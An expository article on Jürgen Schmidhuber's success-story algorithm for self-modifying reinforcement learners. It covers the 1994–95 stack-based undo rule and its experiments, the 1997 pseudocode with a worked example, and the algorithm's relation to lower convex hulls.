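# The success-story algorithm: Schmidhuber's test for keeping or undoing a learner's changes to itself

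## Why a program that changes itself needs a test for its changes

The success-story algorithm (SSA) is for computer programs that learn by changing themselves. Every so often, it compares the rate of reward since the program's latest changes with the rate since some earlier point. If the rate since the latest changes is not higher, SSA undoes them. It tests the remaining changes again at the next comparison.

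The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (1994) first described the scheme, under the name incremental self-improvement, in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*. He wrote this technical report at the Technical University of Munich in November 1994 and revised it in January 1995. Papers from 1995 and 1996 call the undoing procedure environment-independent reinforcement acceleration (EIRA). The scheme had its present name by the time Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) published it in the journal *Machine Learning*, in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*.

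### Policy, reward and reward rate

*Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Schraudolph, 1997) defines a learner's policy as the part of it that can change, and the policy determines which actions the learner takes. The paper calls any procedure that changes the policy a learning algorithm. If the learning algorithm has changeable parts of its own, and these belong to the policy, the policy is self-modifying. Some of the actions it selects alter the policy, so it can also alter the way it alters itself.

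A bicycle courier works from a notebook of rules about which streets to use, which jobs to accept and when to eat. The notebook is her policy. If her manager rewrites it every month by some method of his own, that method is a learning algorithm outside the policy. But the notebook may also contain a rule for revising the notebook itself, such as "every Sunday, find the slowest trip of the week and change its route". Her policy is then self-modifying, because she can rewrite the Sunday rule too. In Schmidhuber's programs, the policy is usually a table of probabilities. The program uses these probabilities to draw its next instruction at random, and some of the instructions change the table.

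Reward is a number that the learner receives from its environment now and then; for the courier it is her fees. R(t) stands for all the reward from the start of life, time 0, up to time t, with R(0) = 0. The reward rate between an earlier time t′ and the present time t is

(R(t) − R(t′)) / (t − t′).

The lower part of the fraction covers all the time, including time spent learning. Suppose the courier earned 1,000 euros in her first 100 hours, so that R(100) = 1,000 and her rate since the start was 10 euros an hour. She then spends 5 hours studying a map and rides for 15 hours at 16 euros an hour. Her rate since hour 100 is 240/20 = 12 euros an hour, which is less than 16 but more than 10, so the map was worth the time. If the map had taken her 10 of those 20 hours, the rate would be 160/20 = 8, and the map would look like a mistake. The rate would pass 10 after about 17 hours of riding,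 so the result depends on when she calculates it.

It also depends on the earlier point, t′. Schmidhuber gives the learner the goal of making R(T) as large as possible, where T is the end of its life, which it need not know in advance. At time t the learner can affect only future reward, so in the journal article Schmidhuber and colleagues restate the goal as making the reward rate over the rest of life, (R(T) − R(t)) / (T − t), exceed the current average. Computing that average requires a starting point, and they ask how many trials to look back over when each outcome depends partly on chance. Looking back over too few makes the average depend heavily on luck, and looking back over too many includes times when the policy was quite different. SSA uses the times of the learner's surviving changes as its starting points.

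### The credit problem

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which past events contributed to a later reward. It is hard for ordinary actions and harder for changes to a policy, because a change can be valuable without producing any reward itself.

If the courier rewrites her Sunday page so that she asks other couriers about their routes instead of guessing, no customer pays her for that. The benefit comes over the following months, through better routes she would not otherwise have written down, and each of those routes will seem to have earned its money alone. Schmidhuber (2011), in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, makes it central to the method that early changes help bring about later ones. SSA therefore credits a change with all the reward since it was made, including reward that came in after later changes. This measure is crude, because it credits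 the Sunday page not only with the money from the routes it led to but also with the money from a rise in parcel prices that happened in the same months.

Schmidhuber also points out that two changes may help together although each does harm by itself. Starting work at six is a waste for the courier if the depot opens at eight, and paying for a key to the depot is a waste if she starts at eight. A test after every change would undo both. Rewards may also come only after long and unknown delays, so a change that has not yet brought a reward is not necessarily bad. For these reasons, his 1995 program can itself postpone the test, but the time it waits counts as elapsed time.

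Standard methods of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from reward, offered little help with any of this. Q-learning, the usual example, estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. As Schmidhuber and colleagues note, the theorem that these estimates converge on the right values assumes unlimited experience and an input that tells the learner everything relevant about its current situation. No proof shows that the estimates converge within a given finite time. Q-learning's objective accounts for neither the computing time used by learning and testing nor the effect of early learning on later learning. Work on bandit problems deals with limited resources. In these problems, a gambler with a fixed sum must find out which of several machines pays best while there is still money left to play it. But the theorems from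 this work do not apply to a learner whose changes affect its later changes.

Most experiments in machine learning consist of trials that start again from the same state, so an experimenter can compare the old policy with the new one as often as necessary. Schmidhuber's learner can't start again, just as the courier can't repeat March with February's notebook. For each past change, the learner has exactly one observation, the reward per unit of time since then. Schmidhuber calls this inductive inference from single experiences, and he grants that the learner will never have a proof that a given change was the true reason for a higher reward rate. In his deliberately absurd example, you might be punished tomorrow for scratching your ear ten years ago, and in general you would have no way of finding out the reason. Undoing a change also restores only the old policy and doesn't reverse what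 the change did to the world. The courier can restore last month's page, but this won't bring back the customers she lost by changing it.

Schmidhuber and colleagues argue that no learning algorithm is good enough to make such a test unnecessary. Almost all possible sequences of problems have solutions with nothing in common, so experience with one problem is useless for the next, and no learning algorithm can be good for all of them. The world that people live in is far more regular than that, but any learning algorithm may still make harmful changes in some environments. Whether a change helps depends on the environment, and a learner without prior knowledge of its environment can only find out by looking at results. Their definition of "learning to learn" therefore excludes improvement by luck and requires a program to measure the effect of early learning on later learning and use the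 measurements to keep some learning strategies and discard others.

### What Schmidhuber had tried by 1994

Schmidhuber had been working on self-improving programs for eight years when he wrote the 1994 report, and its closing section reviews his earlier attempts and what he disliked about each. In 1986 he, Dickmanns and Winklhofer used a genetic algorithm to evolve Prolog programs for simple tasks. A genetic algorithm keeps a pool of candidate programs, copies the better ones and varies the copies by random mutation and by "crossover", which splices parts of two programs together. Mutation and crossover were trivial and never improved, and Schmidhuber wanted to improve them.

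In his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning* (May 1987), Schmidhuber described "meta-evolution", which adds a second pool of programs above the first. The programs in the upper pool modify those in the lower one and receive reward according to how well the lower ones then perform. A third pool can do the same for the second, and so on, in principle without end. Schmidhuber argues in the abstract that every problem is at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it, and that there is no good reason to stop at the first level above the original problem.

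Schmidhuber later said that the explicit stack of levels had seemed unnatural to him. The 1995 report also contains a general criticism of systems in which one fixed learning algorithm tunes another. The extra level "typically just defers the credit assignment problem", because someone or something still has to judge the upper algorithm.

The same thesis tried to fold all the levels into one. It describes "self-referential associating learning mechanisms", which work in a small language that can refer to itself and extend itself. The code that learns and the code that improves learning are therefore of the same kind. *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, a retrospective by Schmidhuber (2020), counts these mechanisms as a first form of reinforcement learning applied to learning itself. At the time, Schmidhuber reported that he had implemented the language and put pressure on it to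 organise itself, but that the results showed no concrete case of self-reference. He thought the computers available to him were clearly too weak to make one likely. The 1995 criticism concerns a problem that faster computers would not have fixed. The combined system could change itself at every level, but it had no convincing global credit assignment, that is, no rule for deciding which changes had been worth making. In a footnote, Schmidhuber makes a similar criticism of Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program for discovering heuristics and heuristics for finding heuristics. He groups it with other earlier systems that left much of their own behaviour unmodifiable, lacked such a global rule, or both.

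In 1992 and 1993 he turned to neural networks. Schmidhuber (1993), in *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels*, describes a recurrent network, one whose units feed back into each other so that it can process sequences, with the means to read and rewrite its own connection strengths, or weights. Every connection has a binary address. One group of output units points to a connection, and its weight then appears on a special input unit. Another group, whose activations form the vector mod(t), points to a connection to be changed, and one further unit, Δ, supplies the amount:

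w(t + 1) = w(t) + Δ(t) · g(‖adr(w) − mod(t)‖²).

Here adr(w) is the address of the weight w, and g is a function close to 1 when the two addresses match and close to 0 otherwise, so that only the chosen weight changes. For a network with n connections, each group needs log₂ n units, rounded up, so a thousand connections require ten units per group. The network also receives its own errors through other input units. So in principle it can run any computable learning algorithm on itself, within the limits of its size and time.

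The paper uses gradient descent to find initial weights that make good use of these powers. After each training sequence, a procedure calculates how a small change in each initial weight would have altered the total error, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. The network cannot change this procedure. Schmidhuber argues that some part of the system must always stay fixed, because algorithms that lead to better evaluations must always be favoured over others: "We may not allow the system to change this basic rule of the game."

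The calculation takes a lot of memory and computing time. For a network with n connections, it stores a number for every pair of them, which is a million numbers when n is a thousand, and the work per time step grows as n² log n. The error function probably also has many local minima, which are settings that no small change improves, even though much better ones exist. A companion paper, *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight Change* (Schmidhuber, 1993), calls the design a thought experiment and reports no trials of it.

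Schmidhuber's main criticism was that the method relies on fixed sequences and, at the end of each one, discards the weights that the network has given itself. Only the starting weights improve slightly from one sequence to the next. He mentioned a simple repair, which is to run the final weights against the best ones so far and keep them if they do better. That is already a test for self-made changes, but it requires running old and new weights against each other, which a learner with a single life cannot do. He wrote that he would prefer a hypothetical system that learns to divide one continuous stream of input for itself instead of starting from training sequences. In 1995 he repeated the objection that a method that needs repeatable sequences generally cannot take the entire learning history into account.

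Schmidhuber's last attempt before the new scheme was based on Levin's universal search, a method that tries out programs in an order that favours probable and fast ones. In theory, it is close to optimal for single problems that one can restart at will, but it carries nothing over from one problem to the next. Schmidhuber had already built a version that stored successful code for later use. In September 1994 he also began to adjust the probabilities. Whenever the search found a program that solved a problem, he slightly raised the probabilities of the instructions in it and let the search continue with the new values.

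This worked. He says that the results looked more impressive at first glance than those in the report that replaced it, at least if one ignores how little built-in knowledge the newer system had. But he was dissatisfied, because he had only a hunch about which probabilities to raise and by how much.

A similar rule that Schmidhuber and colleagues later published shows what can go wrong. At each position in a successful program, the rule raises the probability P of the instruction used there to P + γ(1 − P) and lowers that of every other instruction to (1 − γ)P, where γ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose there are ten instructions, each with a probability of 0.1, and γ is 0.2. After one success, the instruction used has a probability of 0.28 and the other nine have 0.08 each. Over four such positions, the chance of drawing the right instructions for the next problem rises about sixtyfold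 if it needs the same four, but falls to about 41 per cent of what it was if it needs a different one at each position. The rule makes the same adjustment in both cases and includes no later check of whether the adjustment helped.

Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of algorithmic probability, had suggested treating self-improvement as an optimisation problem with a time limit, which universal search could then solve. Schmidhuber replies that the straightforward form of this idea again moves the credit problem up a level, because the search for good probabilities would itself have to be evaluated. Schmidhuber's dissatisfaction with the September experiments led directly to the report of 24 November. In that report, the program's own instructions change the probabilities, and a fixed procedure saves the old values on a stack and restores them if the reward rate has not risen.

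## The 1994–95 version: a stack of self-changes and a rule for undoing them

The machine in the 1995 revision of Schmidhuber's report is a small simulated computer. At the start, every instruction is equally likely, and the machine learns only by changing these probabilities.

### How the machine runs and changes itself

The memory is a row of numbered cells, each holding an integer. In the experiments, the numbering runs from −1,000 to about 100. The cells from −1,000 to just above zero are work cells, which hold data, including inputs from the environment. The rest are program cells, which hold instructions.

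Every program cell i has its own list of probabilities P_ij, one for each number j that the machine may write into it. In an experiment with 19 instructions, j runs from 0 to 18 and every probability starts at 1/19. The table P of all these lists is the learner's policy and has about 1,700 entries.

A pointer marks the current program cell. If it is at cell 20, the machine draws a number from that cell's list, say the number that stands for Add, and writes it into the cell. Add needs three arguments, so the machine draws three more numbers, one each from the lists of cells 21, 22 and 23. It then carries out the addition and moves the pointer to cell 24. When the pointer next comes back to cell 20, the machine draws again and may get a different instruction, so it can make a program more probable but can't store one permanently.

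The arguments are also numbers from 0 to 18, too few to address a thousand work cells, so the machine looks up each address indirectly. If an argument is 3 and cell 3 contains −40, Add uses the number in cell −40.

Other instructions copy numbers, compare them or jump to another place in the program. Together they make the language universal, meaning that any computation that fits in the memory can be written as a sequence of these instructions. A Stop instruction or a syntax error ends the current run and sends the pointer back to the first program cell. The work cells and the environment stay as they are, because this learner's life has no restarts. Schmidhuber and colleagues used a similar but slightly less general language in 1997.

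Of the 17 general instructions, four concern the machine itself. IncP raises the probability of a value j in a program cell i. The machine takes i and j from its memory, along with a whole number c between 1 and 99, and sets

P_ij ← 1 − (c/100)(1 − P_ij), and P_ik ← (c/100) P_ik for every other value k.

If P_ij is 1/19, or about 0.053, and c is 50, the new value is about 0.53 and each of the other 18 probabilities falls by half, so a single instruction can make a large change. DecP lowers P_ij by multiplying it by c/100, then scales up the other probabilities so that they all still add up to 1. GetP copies a probability into a work cell as a whole number (1/19 becomes 526), so a program can inspect the policy before changing it. EndSelfMod marks the end of a group of changes.

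IncP and DecP have no effect if they would push any probability below a floor called MinP, which is 0.001 in the experiments. This keeps every instruction possible, so the machine can always come across a sequence that reverses an earlier mistake. But the floor limits how reliable the machine can become. With 19 possible values, no probability can rise above 1 − 18 × 0.001 = 0.982. Even after perfect training, an instruction with two arguments comes out as intended only about 95 times in 100.

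### When a group of changes is "useful"

The test judges a unit that Schmidhuber calls a self-modification program. It begins with the first change to P after the previous EndSelfMod, or after the start of life, and ends when the machine next executes EndSelfMod. Everything the machine does in between belongs to it, including ordinary arithmetic and actions in the environment. The process is usually less elaborate than the name suggests. The machine draws an IncP, carries on with other things and eventually draws an EndSelfMod. The changes it makes to P in this time form a block.

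Suppose that a self-modification program s starts at time t₁ and ends at time t₂. From t₂ onwards, its payoff/time ratio is

Q(s, t) = (R(t) − R(t₁)) / (t − t₁).

"Payoff" is the report's word for reward, so Q(s, t) is the reward rate since s began. The interval starts with the first change, not with EndSelfMod, so a program that takes a long time to compute its changes has a lower rate.

Schmidhuber defines usefulness recursively. If no earlier program is currently useful, s is useful as long as Q(s, t) is greater than R(t)/t, the average over the machine's whole life. Otherwise, s is useful as long as Q(s, t) is greater than Q(s′, t), where s′ is the most recent useful program before s. The condition must hold at every moment from t₂ to the present. A program that fails once loses its changes, even if a large reward would have come a few steps later.

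This makes the timing of EndSelfMod important. If rewards are never negative, a program that ends before any reward arrives has a ratio of zero, which can't exceed the ratio it is compared with, so the machine immediately undoes the program's changes. In the first of Schmidhuber's experiments, rewards come only every 1,000 time steps. At the start, EndSelfMod has a probability of 1/19 at each draw, so a program stays open for 19 more instructions on average, or about 60 time steps. Most early programs therefore end before a reward arrives, and the machine undoes their changes, whatever they are.

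The machine can learn to wait longer before evaluation, because the probability of EndSelfMod is part of the policy it can modify. Schmidhuber wanted this so that the machine could allow for delayed rewards and for changes that help only in combination. But a program can't put off evaluation forever, since the floor gives EndSelfMod at least a one-in-a-thousand chance at each draw. The average wait is therefore at most 1,000 instructions.

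### The stack and the loop that never changes

Just before IncP or DecP changes a program cell's list, the machine puts an entry on the stack. The entry has five fields:

- t, the current time
- R, the total reward so far
- address, the number of the program cell
- oldP, the cell's complete list of probabilities before the change
- first, a pointer to the entry for the first change in the same block.

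The field called first lets the machine find a block's starting time from any of its entries. In the 1997 pseudocode, separate entries called tags hold the times and rewards needed for the comparison. The bottom entry of the stack has t = 0 and R = 0, and the machine never removes it. This entry stands for the start of the machine's life, so the machine can compare the oldest block with the average reward since time 0 in the same way as it compares any other block with the one below.

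After every instruction, the machine runs the following loop, which no instruction can change:

1. If a self-modification program is still open, do nothing.
2. If the stack is empty apart from the bottom entry, stop. Otherwise, let B be the program whose changes are on top of the stack and A the program below it, or the start of life if there is none.
3. If Q(B, t) is greater than Q(A, t), stop.
4. Otherwise, remove the top entry, put its old probabilities back into the table and return to step 2.

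The loop compares only the top two programs, A and the newer B, although the stack may hold a hundred blocks. This is enough because the reward rate since A combines the rate between A and B with the rate since B. If the rate since B is higher than the rate since A, it is also higher than the rate between A and B. It therefore raises the rate since A, and raises the rate since anything older by less, because there it is averaged over a longer time. So if A was ahead of the program below it when B began, it is still ahead.

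Schmidhuber repeats the comparison after undoing B because removing each entry takes one time step, and the reward rates fall while the machine restores old values. The rate since a recent point falls proportionally faster than the rate since an earlier one, so A may then fail the comparison too.

Suppose that A began at step 100, when the total reward was 10, and B began at step 149, when it was 15. The total has since reached 20 and stopped rising. At step 198, the rate since B is 5/49 and the rate since A is 10/98, which are equal. The machine undoes B because its rate is no longer higher than A's. It keeps A for now, because 10/98 is greater than the lifetime average of 20/198. But if B made two changes, undoing them takes until step 200. The rate since A is then 10/100, which equals the lifetime average of 20/200, so the machine undoes A too.

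In principle, this can continue until the stack is empty. A long self-modification program can cause the same series of reversals, since no tests take place until it ends, and by then several older programs may no longer pass. The 1995 loop makes a new comparison after undoing each entry. If a reward arrives halfway through, the loop may stop with only part of a block undone, whereas the 1997 version always restores the whole block before comparing again.

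Testing after every instruction is the strictest schedule possible. In a later book chapter, *A general method for incremental self-improvement and multiagent learning* (1999), Schmidhuber runs the test only at certain times, called checkpoints, and undoes nothing between them, which leaves time for delayed rewards to arrive. The 1995 report mentions a cruder form of protection, in which an outside teacher who thinks the current policy is valuable prevents the loop from undoing it.

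### The first experiment: writing 30 numbers

Schmidhuber says that his experiments are "not designed to impress but to illustrate basic aspects of the system". He describes single lives, without statistical evaluation or comparison with other learning methods. He warns that the choice of instructions matters a great deal, since a task may take a few minutes with one set and a day with another. He also accepts that a conventional learner with suitable built-in knowledge would be faster on many toy problems, because his machine has to search for ways of learning as well as solutions.

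The first task uses 30 variables, numbered 0 to 29, which all start at zero. Every 1,000 time steps, the machine receives a reward equal to the number of variables whose value matches their number. The variables then return to zero and a new round begins. Variable 0 starts with the correct value, so a machine that does nothing earns 1 per round. The maximum is 30. The machine accesses the variables with two instructions: Write, which copies a number from a work cell into a variable, and Read, which copies a number from a variable into a work cell.

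The machine has to discover that Write is the only one of its 19 instructions that can affect the reward, and that the value written has to match the number of the variable. It also has to cope with work cells that are never cleared. These soon fill with large, irregular numbers from earlier computations, and instructions that worked before may then do something else.

These experiments measured time by counting operations. Each operation that went through a cell's whole list of probabilities counted as one step, whether it drew an instruction, drew an argument, or saved or restored a list on the stack. Other operations were not counted. Schmidhuber used this count because direct measurements of processor time were unreliable. Each life lasted a billion steps, or a million rounds, which took a Sun workstation about half a day.

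For the control, he switched off the effect of IncP and DecP, so that the machine drew its instructions with equal probabilities all its life. It earned 1.41 per round on average, 1 of which came from variable 0, and showed no significant improvement. With self-modification on, the total reward was about 18.7 million out of a possible 30 million, against 1.41 million for the control. Most of the improvement came early:

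| Rounds completed | Average reward per round at that time | Entries on the stack | Surviving self-modification programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10.5 | 66 | 40 |
| 400,000 | 19.3 | 131 | 90 |
| 1,000,000 | 23.7 | 185 | 132 |

The average was still rising at the end. The machine first wrote all 30 variables correctly in round 286,918, but its average shortly afterwards was only 18.2. Schmidhuber attributes the difference to the remaining randomness in its behaviour. The floor on the probabilities makes some of this randomness unavoidable.

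The test undid almost all of the machine's changes to its table. The machine made 36,729 changes in the first million steps and 9,045 in the second million, but the stack then held only 49 entries. The rate of changes also fell, to about 4,000 per million steps after ten million steps, though it later rose to 6,600.

A change that had survived for some time was fairly safe, because the loop could reach it only after undoing everything above it on the stack. Schmidhuber reports that in his experiments the loop hardly ever got further down than the ten most recent surviving programs, and that when the stack had 120 entries, the oldest 100 seemed likely to last for the rest of the machine's life. Losses could still add up over a longer period. In the writing task, the stack shrank from 167 entries at step 80 million to 131 at step 400 million, and it never came close to its limit of 10,000.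 For longer lives, Schmidhuber suggests a circular stack, in which new entries overwrite the oldest ones, so that the loop can no longer undo the oldest changes.

### Did the machine learn how to learn?

Schmidhuber looked through the 167 entries on the stack at step 80 million for changes that affected how the machine changed itself. Five had altered the probability of IncP in program cell 14, and eight had altered the probability of EndSelfMod in various cells. He suggests that one may interpret such entries as "learning how to learn".

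This evidence is weak. If each of the 167 surviving changes had involved one of the 19 values at random, about nine would have involved EndSelfMod. The five changes to IncP in cell 14 are less likely to be a coincidence, but many of the surviving changes were concentrated in a few cells, and Schmidhuber doesn't report how many others affected that cell.

The control run can't settle the question either. It compares a machine that changes its policy with one that never does, and the large difference between them shows that the surviving changes were worth having. The report doesn't include a machine that makes random changes at a fixed rate and undoes them by the same rule, which would be needed to find out whether changes to the self-changing instructions contributed anything. It also doesn't include a machine that changes itself and undoes nothing, which would be needed to measure the contribution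 of the test itself.

The surviving programs were also very simple. At the end of the writing task, 132 of them accounted for 185 changes, or about 1.4 each. The language allows a self-modification program to be any learning algorithm, but a long, specific one is very unlikely to be drawn at random, and nothing on the stack looked like one. In practice, the machine did something closer to trying small random changes and keeping the ones after which reward came in faster.

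Schmidhuber puts more emphasis on how performance improved. At about step 109 million, the machine got 21 variables right for the first time, and it took almost another 100 million steps to do better. It then reached 23, 24, 25 and 26 within 18 million steps, before progress slowed again. He compares this with the history of science, in which a revolutionary discovery makes a series of smaller ones possible. He thinks the machine had found a change that made further useful changes easier to find.

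### The second experiment: a maze

The same pattern appeared in a maze that Schmidhuber took from a 1991 paper by the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton. The paper is about Dyna, a type of learner that builds a model of its world and uses it to plan. The maze is a grid of 9 by 6 fields, with seven blocked. The machine controls an agent that can move one field north, south, east or west. When the agent reaches the goal, the machine receives a reward of 100 and the agent goes back to the start. The shortest route takes 14 moves.

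Schmidhuber's machine senses only whether each of the four neighbouring fields is blocked and whether the agent is at the goal, whereas Sutton's learner received its exact position as input. Several fields produce the same input, so the maze is partially observable, meaning that the current input leaves out some relevant information about the learner's situation. The machine also has to learn that these inputs are worth reading.

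With self-modification switched off, the agent needed 12,637 time steps on average to get from the start to the goal, and its fastest trip in a billion steps took 168. With self-modification on, the average had fallen to 79.7 by the end, about 160 times shorter, and was still falling. That average includes the time spent saving and restoring probabilities. The fastest trip took 22 steps. By the end, 104 self-modification programs had survived.

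By step 2.75 million, the agent had reached the goal 1,951 times, and its shortest trip had taken 83 steps. It did not improve on this for the next 5.28 million steps, about twice as long as it had been running until then. From step 8.04 million, it broke its record six times in about 2.5 million steps, with trips of 73, 68, 63, 57, 50 and 32 steps. Meanwhile, the number of surviving programs rose from 17 to 22.

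Luck could produce some of these records, since each is a single best result. But if the policy had stayed the same, new records would have become rarer. In a series of independent trials with the same odds, the nth trial has at most a 1/n chance of setting a record, and doubling the number of trials adds about 0.7 new records on average. Six records in such a short time suggest that the policy had improved. They don't suggest that one discovery had made the next ones easier, because a few changes that each shortened the route independently would produce the same pattern.

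Schmidhuber then repeated the maze experiment with corrupted inputs. Progress was much slower at first. At step 383 million, the fastest trip took 51 steps, and over the next 533 million steps the machine improved this only to 50. It then broke its record 13 times in about 100 million steps, reaching 20 by step 1,015 million. The number of surviving programs rose from 96 to 137 during this period. When the run ended at step 1.5 billion, the fastest trip took 18 steps. Schmidhuber reports no average trip length and no control for this run.

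The machine with bad inputs ended up with a faster trip than the one with good inputs, which is surprising even given its 50% more time. One explanation is that the task hardly requires inputs. The agent always starts from the same field, so the machine can learn a fixed series of moves, stored in successive program cells, and follow it without using its inputs, because the pointer's position serves as memory.

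This would also help to explain why the average trip in the first maze run was so much longer than the fastest one. With the maze task's 21 instructions, the floor keeps every probability at or below 0.98, so even a perfectly learned series of 22 moves would run without a mistake only about 64% of the time. After a mistake, the pointer may no longer match the agent's position, so the machine would make the learned moves from the wrong place.

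## The 1997 version: the algorithm step by step

In 1995, the test was part of one machine and ran after almost every instruction. In their 1997 journal article, Schmidhuber and colleagues turned it into a general procedure that runs only at certain moments and works with any learning method that changes a policy.

### What changed from 1995

Each run of the test is called an SSA call. The learner keeps all its changes between calls, so a dip in the reward rate doesn't affect them if the rate has recovered by the next call. The 1995 version undid a self-modification program's changes after such a dip.

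Schmidhuber's 1995 stack stored the time and the total reward with every saved list of probabilities. The 1997 stack stores them in separate entries called tags. Each tag holds the time of an SSA call and the total reward at that time. The other entries hold only the old values of whatever the learner has changed. The changes between two successive SSA calls form a block, and their old values are stored together on the stack, directly above the tag for the first call.

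The 1997 version also treats a learning algorithm as an action like any other, except that it can change the policy. The action can be a single instruction that raises one probability, a training procedure for a neural network, or a statistical analysis of everything that has happened so far. Time spent learning counts, so a slow learning method has to lead to enough extra reward to make up for the time it takes. In one of the article's two implementations, the only learning action is an adaptive version of Levin search. Schmidhuber and colleagues also suggest using Q-learning as a learning action in environments that may not meet the conditions of its convergence theorem.

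With any such method, before a learning action runs, the learner must identify and copy the parts of the policy that the action will change. Little has to be copied for an instruction that alters one list of probabilities, but a training step that adjusts every weight in a million-weight network would require copying all million weights.

### The basic cycle

The policy is a list of components, usually probability distributions over the possible next actions. The learner also has an internal state, which holds its inputs and its memory. The "evaluation criterion" is the condition that triggers an SSA call, and the general scheme leaves it open. In plain pseudocode, the algorithm is:

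```
At time 0, start with an empty stack S, an initial policy
and an initial internal state. Then repeat:

  1. Execute actions chosen by the policy until
       (a) the evaluation criterion holds, or
       (b) the next chosen action will change the policy.
  2. If the evaluation criterion holds, run SSA.
  3. If the chosen action will change the policy, copy the
     components it will change onto S. Then execute it.
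  4. If the learner's life is over, stop.

SSA.1  Let t be the current time.
       If S contains no tag, push the tag (t, R(t)) and leave SSA.
       Otherwise, let b be the time of the top tag and a the time
       of the next tag down, or 0 if there is only one tag.

SSA.2  Work out the reward rates since b and since a:
         rate_b = (R(t) - R(b)) / (t - b)
         rate_a = (R(t) - R(a)) / (t - a)
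       If rate_b is higher than rate_a, push the tag (t, R(t))
       and leave SSA.
       Otherwise, pop everything above the tag for time b and
       put the old values back into the policy.
       Pop that tag as well, and go to SSA.1.
```

Every SSA call ends by pushing a new tag to mark the start of the next block, even if the call has just undone several blocks. If an SSA call and a policy change are due at the same time, the call comes first. The learner then applies the change to the policy SSA leaves in place, which may be older than the one that selected the change.

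In the pseudocode, SSA can never undo changes made before its first call. There is no tag yet at that call, so SSA pushes one without making a comparison. The earlier changes lie below this tag, and SSA removes only entries above a tag. The 1995 loop could undo its oldest block because the clock for that block started at its first change. In the 1997 version, the clock for the earliest changes would start at time 0, so their rate would equal the lifetime average. The learner can still reverse these changes by making new ones, and the problem doesn't arise if the first SSA call comes before the first change.

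### The success-story criterion

Let t₁, t₂, …, t_V be the times of the tags that have survived an SSA call, from the oldest to the newest, just before SSA pushes the new tag. The call ensures that

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < … < (R(t) − R(t_V))/(t − t_V).

This is the success-story criterion. The first term is the average reward rate over the learner's whole life, and each later term is the rate since one of the surviving tags. The more recent the tag, the higher the rate since then must be. If no tag survives, there is nothing to compare, and Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, counts the criterion as trivially met.

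The criterion holds at the end of each call, but the reward rates may change immediately afterwards. Until the next call, the surviving changes stay in place on the assumption that they will remain useful.

### A worked example

Suppose that a learner has made three SSA calls, at t = 100, 200 and 300, when its total reward was 10, 30 and 60. All three tags have survived. A fourth call comes at t = 400, when the total is 80. The stack then looks like this:

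```
top      old values for the changes between 300 and 400
         tag (300, 60)
         old values for the changes between 200 and 300
         tag (200, 30)
         old values for the changes between 100 and 200
         tag (100, 10)
bottom   old values for any changes before 100
```

SSA starts with the two newest tags. Since t = 300, the learner has received 20 units of reward in 100 steps, a rate of 0.20. Since t = 200, it has received 50 units in 200 steps, a rate of 0.25. The newest tag fails because its rate is lower, so SSA restores the old values above it and removes the tag. The policy is now the same as it was at t = 300.

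SSA then compares the tags at 200 and 100. For simplicity, suppose undoing the block took no time. The rate since t = 200 is still 0.25, and the rate since t = 100 is 70/300, about 0.233. The tag at 200 passes, so SSA pushes the new tag (400, 80) and the learner carries on. The lifetime average is 80/400 = 0.20, so the criterion holds, with 0.20 < 0.233 < 0.25.

The learner received its last 20 units while using changes that SSA has now undone. These units and the time it took to earn them still count towards the rates since the older tags.

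With a different total at t = 400, SSA would have undone more blocks or none:

| Total reward at t = 400 | Tags that survive |
|---|---|
| More than 90 | 100, 200 and 300 |
| More than 70, up to 90 | 100 and 200 |
| More than 40, up to 70 | 100 |
| 40 or less | None |

The last case would require negative rewards, since the total was already 60 at t = 300. With a total of exactly 90, the rates since 300 and since 200 would both be 0.30. SSA treats a tie as a failure, so it undoes a block if the reward rate stays the same after it.

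### Why it is enough to compare two tags

SSA compares only the top two tags, but the criterion covers all of them. The argument for the 1995 loop also works here, and it is easier to see with the rates between tags. Let a be the time of an older tag, b the time of a newer one and t the present. The rate since a is

(R(t) − R(a))/(t − a) = w · (R(b) − R(a))/(b − a) + (1 − w) · (R(t) − R(b))/(t − b),

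where w = (b − a)/(t − a) is the share of the time that falls between the two tags. The rate since a is therefore a weighted average of the other two. So comparing the rate since b with the rate since a always gives the same result as comparing it with the rate between a and b.

This explains the first threshold in the table. Between t = 200 and t = 300, the learner received an average reward of 0.30 per step. For the tag at 300 to survive at t = 400, the learner must average more than 0.30 per step after t = 300. That is more than 30 units over those 100 steps, so its total at t = 400 must be above 90.

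The rate between two tags depends only on numbers already on the stack, so it never changes. In the example, the rates are 0.10 from the start of life to the first tag, then 0.20 and 0.30. An SSA call adds the rate from the top tag to the present to the end of this list, then removes tags from the top until the last rate is higher than the one before it. The lower rates were already in rising order and removing tags from the top doesn't change them, so the whole list is in rising order when the call ends. In the example, removing the top tag turns 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.20 into 0.10, 0.20, 0.25.

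The success-story criterion follows from this order. The lifetime average is the time-weighted average of all the rates in the list. The rate since the first tag leaves out the lowest rate, so it must be higher. The rate since the second tag also leaves out the next lowest, so it is higher still, and so on up to the newest tag.

### The surviving tags as corners of a convex hull

On a graph of total reward against time, each SSA call gives a point (t, R(t)). The reward rate between two calls is the slope of the line joining their points. The points for the surviving tags and the present therefore form a line that starts at the origin and gets steeper at every tag.

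In geometry, this line is called a lower hull. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Wenk (2016), in *Convex Hulls*, compares it to a rubber band that snaps tight around pins on a board. The lower hull is the part of the band that runs underneath the pins, from the leftmost to the rightmost. If we ignore the time spent on undoing, the surviving tags are the corners of the lower hull of the points at all SSA calls so far, starting from the origin.

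We can see this by comparing SSA with the usual algorithm for finding a lower hull. Wenk's version sorts the points from left to right, then goes through them in order, keeping a stack of possible corners. For each new point, it checks whether the path from the second corner from the top of the stack, through the top corner, to the new point turns left. If not, it removes the top corner and checks again. Once the path turns left, or only one corner remains, it adds the new point.

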